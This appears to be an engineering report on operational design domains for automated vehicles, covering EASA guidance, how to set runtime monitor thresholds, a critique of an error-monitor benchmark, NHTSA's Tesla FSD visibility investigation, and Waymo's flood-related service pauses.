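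In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It also lists questions for authorities to put to applicants. Applicants can partly answer some of them with an ODD derived from data.

| EASA's question, in short | What a derived ODD supplies | What has to come from elsewhere |
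|---|---|---|
| What are the boundaries of the intended domain? | Written limits, with a measured error rate inside them | Limits unrelated to perception, such as ice on the road |
| What should nobody use the system for? | The rejected clusters | Misuse that no recording shows |
| Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? | The number of test images in each cluster and near the boundary | Tests with faults, such as a broken camera |
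| How does the evidence connect to the safety assessment? | An error rate for each cluster | Hazardous situations, exposures and runs of misses |
| How will the operator detect degraded performance and data drift? | Limits and error rates to compare with new data | Monitoring and fresh labelled data |

EASA's guidance separates the operational domain from the ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) connects the two to different parts of the design, with the ODD belonging to the machine-learning part, and names defining both domains and tracing one to the other as a key remaining challenge. According to the paper, EASA sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its machine-learning part. Deriving an ODD from a detector's errors helps define the narrower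 domain, but it can't show that the wider system will stay inside it.

Most of this material is still provisional. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist or team with people, and describes its objectives as usable but not definitive. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue that extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. A separate EASA proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications on trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. An applicant who derives an ODD today should expect the required evidence to change.

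EASA also expects configuration control, which means tracking which version of a system the evidence applies to. ISCaP makes this fairly easy for an ordinary ODD. Its claims depend on the perception task and not on the particular detector, so after retraining, engineers rerun the tests, replace the error rates and recalculate the sum. A derived ODD makes this harder because engineers also use the detector's errors to choose which clusters to accept. If the retrained detector fails in light rain, they have to remove that cluster from the ODD, which changes the exposures of all the others. They then have to issue a new ODD with the new detector and recalculate the safety claim for that pair.

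## Detecting during operation that conditions have left the domain

A written ODD protects a vehicle only if the vehicle can detect when conditions no longer satisfy it. *Operational Design Domain*, an introduction by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes continuously checking actual conditions against the specification. When the vehicle leaves the ODD, it carries out a fallback that engineers defined in advance, such as driving to a nearby car park and waiting there.

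The runtime monitor repeats four steps:

1. It measures every condition that the ODD's rules mention.
2. It compares the measurements with the limits. For a kernel region, it calculates the affinity score of the current conditions and compares that with the threshold.
3. It allows for measurement error and for the time that the check and the response take.
4. If the conditions are outside the ODD or about to leave it, it starts a response, such as warning the driver, slowing down or stopping.

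The monitor also needs a rule for missing measurements. A monitor that treats "no fog reading" as "no fog" would keep the automated function on after the fog sensor fails. Counting an unknown condition as outside the ODD is safer, but every sensor fault then reduces the function's availability.

*Introducing Distributed ODD Awareness*, a talk for the US Transportation Research Board, says that monitoring every ODD attribute with onboard sensors alone may be impractical, and proposes adding outside sensors and databases. Outside data can also arrive earlier. A roadside station can report fog two kilometres ahead, whereas a vehicle can usually measure fog only where it already is. The Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR) considers such advance information the main way road authorities support automated vehicles today.

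### Setting the alarm threshold

In an invented example, a car drives into a fog bank at 90 km/h (25 metres per second). Its ODD requires visibility of at least 150 metres. Visibility falls by 12 metres for every 100 metres the car drives, and the sensor can overestimate it by up to 10%. The monitor raises an alarm only after the readings have stayed below a threshold for 4 seconds, so that a single bad reading has no effect. The driver then needs 10 seconds to take over.

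Suppose the engineers set the alarm threshold at the ODD's visibility limit of 150 metres. If the sensor reads 10% too high, the true visibility is 136 metres when the reading reaches 150. It falls to 124 metres by the time the alarm sounds and 94 metres by the time the driver takes over. By then the car has driven about 460 metres outside the ODD while relying on its detector.

The alarm therefore has to come while conditions are still inside the ODD. The threshold on the sensor reading should be

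T = (1 + ε)(L + *g* · *s*)

where L is the true limit, *g* is the fall in visibility per metre driven, *s* is the distance the car covers during the check and the response, and ε is the largest share by which the sensor reads too high. The table applies this to four responses, assuming gentle braking at 2 m/s².

| Response | Distance covered, including the check | Fall in visibility | Alarm threshold |
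|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to a stop in the lane | 256 m | 31 m | 199 m |
| Driver takes over within 10 seconds | 350 m | 42 m | 211 m |
| Wait 10 seconds for the driver, then brake to a stop | 506 m | 61 m | 232 m |
| Drive on to an exit 1 km ahead | 1,100 m | 132 m | 310 m |

Stopping in the lane needs the smallest margin, but a stationary car in fog endangers the traffic behind it. A driverless car that has to reach an exit needs a visibility threshold more than twice the true limit. If visibility stayed at 250 metres, the car couldn't use its automated function even though its detector would work well enough.

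Engineers can reduce the margin with a more accurate sensor or a shorter check, although a shorter check lets more bad readings through. Driving more slowly also reduces it. At 45 km/h, the car covers half the distance in the same 14 seconds, and the threshold for a driver takeover falls from 211 to 188 metres.

The margin also depends on a guess about how abruptly the fog begins. If visibility fell by 60 metres for every 100 metres driven, the takeover threshold would be 396 metres. A car designed for the most abrupt fog bank on record would switch off its function on many ordinary misty mornings.

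A monitor that uses the recent trend as well as the latest reading could keep a small margin when fog sets in gradually and a large one when it sets in abruptly. *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* presents a framework for learning monitors of this general kind, which predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD.

### Returning to the ODD, and slowing down first

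If the car switches its function back on at the same visibility threshold that triggers a takeover, the function can switch on and off repeatedly in steady fog. With a true visibility of 211 metres and a sensor error of up to 10% either way, readings can range from 190 to 232 metres, on both sides of the threshold.

Engineers set a stricter threshold for re-entering the domain than for leaving it. To rule out repeated switching between the two states in steady fog, the re-entry threshold has to be at least 1.1/0.9 times the exit threshold, or about 258 metres. Since fog often comes in patches, engineers can also require the readings to stay above the re-entry threshold for several minutes.

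Warnings can come in stages. The car could display a notice when measured visibility falls below 300 metres and sound a request to take over at 211. A driver who has seen the notice will probably respond to the request faster. But drivers will learn to ignore the notice if visibility usually recovers after it appears.

A car can also restrict its automated driving before stopping it entirely. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell's engineering thesis from the University of Waterloo, proposes that a vehicle modify a stored version of its ODD while driving, according to what its systems can currently do. The vehicle can then respond in a way that suits its remaining capabilities. Colwell implemented the approach to show that it is workable.

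If its lidar failed at night, a car with a restricted mode could continue at a speed that suits the camera's shorter range, which was 135 metres in the simulator tests by Eichenseer and colleagues. Without that mode, the car would have to stop or hand over to a driver.

Colwell addresses system failures, but engineers could treat weather the same way. A car might drive at up to 90 km/h when visibility is at least 150 metres, and at up to 40 km/h when it is at least 60 metres. Each speed then has its own ODD and needs its own evidence. Slowing down shortens the braking distance and gives the detector more images of each object before the car reaches it, but it doesn't make the images clearer. If the detector never recognises a certain kind of trailer in fog, a slower car will still hit it, though with less force.

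New conditions can also make a car's current position unsafe, even if the car has an ODD that covers them. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives the example of a car following another on a motorway when it starts to rain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and the following car takes one second to react. If both can brake equally hard on a dry road, a gap of 25 metres is enough. When rain starts, the following car can brake at only 5 m/s² and must assume the car ahead can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs a gap of about 35 metres. It is now 10 metres too close, and dropping back at 2 metres per second takes five seconds.

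In such cases, Fraunhofer IKS uses two thresholds to decide whether the car continues driving or performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. One concerns whether the car can still brake hard enough to avoid a collision if the car ahead makes an emergency stop, and the other how long it takes to become safe again.

### Checking the conditions and checking the detector

An error monitor predicts whether the detector is wrong at this moment, and its result can conflict with the ODD monitor's. For example, a detector can miss a cyclist half hidden behind a van on a clear day inside the ODD, but it may find every car for several minutes in fog outside the ODD.

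An error monitor and an ODD monitor can't replace each other. Engineers also train and test the error monitor on recorded images, so if it raises no alarm in conditions that nobody recorded, that is no evidence that the detector is right. The ODD monitor checks only the conditions, and a detector still makes some errors in conditions where it is reliable on average.

Sun's Waterloo dissertation, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, describes a monitor that runs during driving. To make its safety warnings more accurate, the monitor uses a Bayesian network that represents what engineers learned about failure probabilities in testing.

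Salvi and colleagues built an error monitor that raises an alarm when the rules of their dataclouds predict a missed object. They compared it with three other classifiers trained on the same data and with a monitor that raises alarms at random. They tested only on validation images inside the ODD.

Each of the benchmark's three scores is the share of images that fall into one cell of this table:

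| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector missed an object | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
| Detector missed nothing | Availability cost | No score |

Formally, an image gets a safety score of 0 if the detector made an error and nothing raised an alarm, and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is the average score with the monitor minus the average without it. Residual hazard is the average score of an ideal system that knows every true label minus the average with the monitor. Availability cost is the equivalent loss on a mission score, which is 0 when the monitor raises an alarm for no reason.

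Suppose the detector misses something in 40 of 100 images, and a monitor raises an alarm on 10 of those 40 and on 6 of the other 60. The monitor's safety gain is 0.10, its residual hazard is 0.30 and its availability cost is 0.06.

### What the benchmark found

Salvi and colleagues published these scores for missed objects of any kind. The last column adds the first two.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain + hazard |
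|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.2018 | 0.1942 | 0.2357 | 0.396 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.1846 | 0.2902 | 0.2082 | 0.475 |
| Decision tree | 0.1935 | 0.2209 | 0.2064 | 0.414 |
| Neural network | 0.0327 | 0.4422 | 0.0497 | 0.475 |
| Datacloud monitor | 0.0175 | 0.3968 | 0.0145 | 0.414 |

The datacloud monitor had the lowest availability cost, but also the lowest safety gain. Random alarms caught more than eleven times as many errors. The study's abstract claims "a better increase in safety" than state-of-the-art monitors while maintaining availability, but the scores support only the availability claim. Even that is a weak achievement, because the monitor raised an alarm on only about 3% of images, and a monitor that never raises an alarm has an availability cost of zero.

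Salvi and colleagues argue that the safety gain was low because the detector was already reliable inside its ODD, which left little to gain. The last column of the table contradicts this. Every image with a missed object counts towards either safety gain or residual hazard, so the two add up to the detector's error rate, which is also the highest safety gain a monitor could achieve. About four in ten images inside the derived ODD still had a missed object, so there were many errors for a monitor to catch.

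The sums should also be equal, since every monitor watched the same detector on the same images, but they range from 0.396 to 0.475. The published decimals suggest that the scores were calculated with different denominators. The scores of the decision tree and the datacloud monitor correspond to whole numbers of images divided by 2,626, the size of the full validation set. Those of naive Bayes and the neural network correspond almost exactly to whole numbers divided by 2,291, which is 87% of the full set, the share inside the ODD. With these denominators, all four monitors have the same number of images with a missed object, 1,088.

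Most likely, all the tests used the 2,291 images inside the ODD, and some of the results were divided by the wrong total. The random monitor's scores support this explanation because they correspond to 1,149 alarms, which is 50% of 2,291, as expected from a coin toss, but only 44% of 2,626. However, its count of images with a missed object comes to 1,040, which this explanation doesn't account for. If the explanation is right, the detector missed something in 47% of the images inside the ODD.

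The reconstructed counts also show how well each monitor distinguished images with a missed object from the others.

| Monitor | Alarms on images with a miss | Alarms on images without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 51% | 49% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 45% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% |
| Datacloud monitor | 4.2% | 3.2% |

None of the monitors was clearly better than chance. The datacloud monitor raised 84 alarms, of which 46 were correct. The same number of alarms placed at random would include about 40 correct ones on average, and a difference of six could easily be luck.

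One probable cause is that the monitors receive only the eight recorded conditions, such as weather and brightness, which don't include how far away an object is or how much of it is hidden. The datacloud monitor is further limited because the ODD already excludes the two clouds whose rules predict errors. The rules of the remaining clouds mostly predict that the detector is right, so the monitor rarely raises an alarm, even though the detector still makes many errors.

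The argument that there was little to gain is stronger for hazardous misses, meaning misses in the marked region ahead of the vehicle. By the same reconstruction, only 13 images had a hazardous miss, so no monitor could have a safety gain much above 0.005. The datacloud monitor caught none, so its safety gain was zero. But 84 randomly placed alarms would also miss all 13 about 60% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about the monitor. The neural network caught 11 of the 13, but it raised an alarm on 77% of all images, and random alarms at that rate would catch about ten. Comparing the monitors on hazardous misses would require a test set with many more of them.

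Even a low availability cost per image can be a nuisance on the road. At ten images a second, an availability cost of 0.0145 corresponds to a false alarm every seven seconds on average. Weather and lighting change slowly, so the false alarms would probably come in long stretches, when the vehicle couldn't use its detector even though it was working. Salvi and colleagues note that the much higher availability costs of some other monitors would lead to frequent requests for the driver to take over.

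### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software fails to recognise poor visibility. The software can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must supervise it at all times. The case is therefore relevant to detecting degraded conditions and warning the driver in time, but it doesn't test an operational design domain for driverless operation.

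FSD relies entirely on cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021 and sent its vehicles a degradation detection system as a software update. The system is meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes, and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The document opening the new stage (NHTSA, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 3,203,754, up from about 2.4 million, and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The trade publication Just Auto reports that NHTSA is also examining whether six more crashes are related.

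In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, such as glare and airborne material, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Like the 150-metre threshold in the fog example, an alert just before impact leaves the driver no time to take over.

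Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the vehicles had had it, which suggests that most of the nine would have needed some other remedy.

Tesla also stated in an April 2025 earnings call that a new capability, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Even if true, the claim doesn't cover fog or dust. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

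Tesla has made broader claims in public. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, quotes the company's statement that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and chief executive Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision.

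Much of the letter concerns delays. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise a problem after something that obscures its view comes into sight, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages. An engineer would need the same intervals to set an alarm threshold. NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it can't recognise at all.

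In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver who is watching the road can easily miss a silent yellow message, though Tesla may have wanted to annoy drivers less, which can be sensible if most alerts are unnecessary. NHTSA also asks how Tesla has reduced false detections of poor visibility and whether this caused the system to miss more real ones.

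Calculating how often FSD crashes in fog or glare requires its mileage in poor visibility as well as the count of nine crashes. NHTSA has requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, but not the mileage in poor visibility. It also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes may be higher.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. As of the July letter, the investigation was still open and NHTSA described the defect as alleged.

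### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so the company has to keep them away from conditions they can't handle or make sure they respond correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected the water as potentially impassable and continued at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the vehicle into a creek in San Antonio.

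In this case the detection worked but the response was wrong, because slowing down helps only in conditions that the vehicle can handle at a lower speed, and deep water isn't one of them. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it had already narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It used weather-related controls and map changes to do this while it worked on a final remedy.

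A month later, detection came too late to keep another empty Waymo vehicle out of deep water during a storm in Atlanta. The company told CBS News that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any warning (*Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities over severe*). Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo uses official warnings, among other signals, to prepare its fleet. The company also monitors forecasts and live weather, but any part of its monitoring that waits for an official warning is delayed at least as long as the warning. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, and then in four Texas cities because severe weather was forecast there.

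On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area at about 11 a.m., when streets were already flooded. One vehicle had blocked a flooded intersection and another stood disabled on a flooded road, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. A stopped vehicle can become an obstacle, which is a good reason to act before stopping is its only option.

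Waymo told riders in its app that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear" (quoted in Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded*, 2026). This re-entry rule has two requirements, and the forecast requirement prevents service from restarting during a short break between storms.

The following week, Waymo acted earlier, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms. It planned to restore service gradually as the weather improved. In a blog post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), the company wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads".

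Pausing a whole region doesn't depend on each vehicle recognising deep water in time, but it takes vehicles off streets that never flood. In May, Waymo told AccuWeather that it was working on limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur. If the company can identify those areas reliably, vehicles elsewhere could keep driving in heavy rain.
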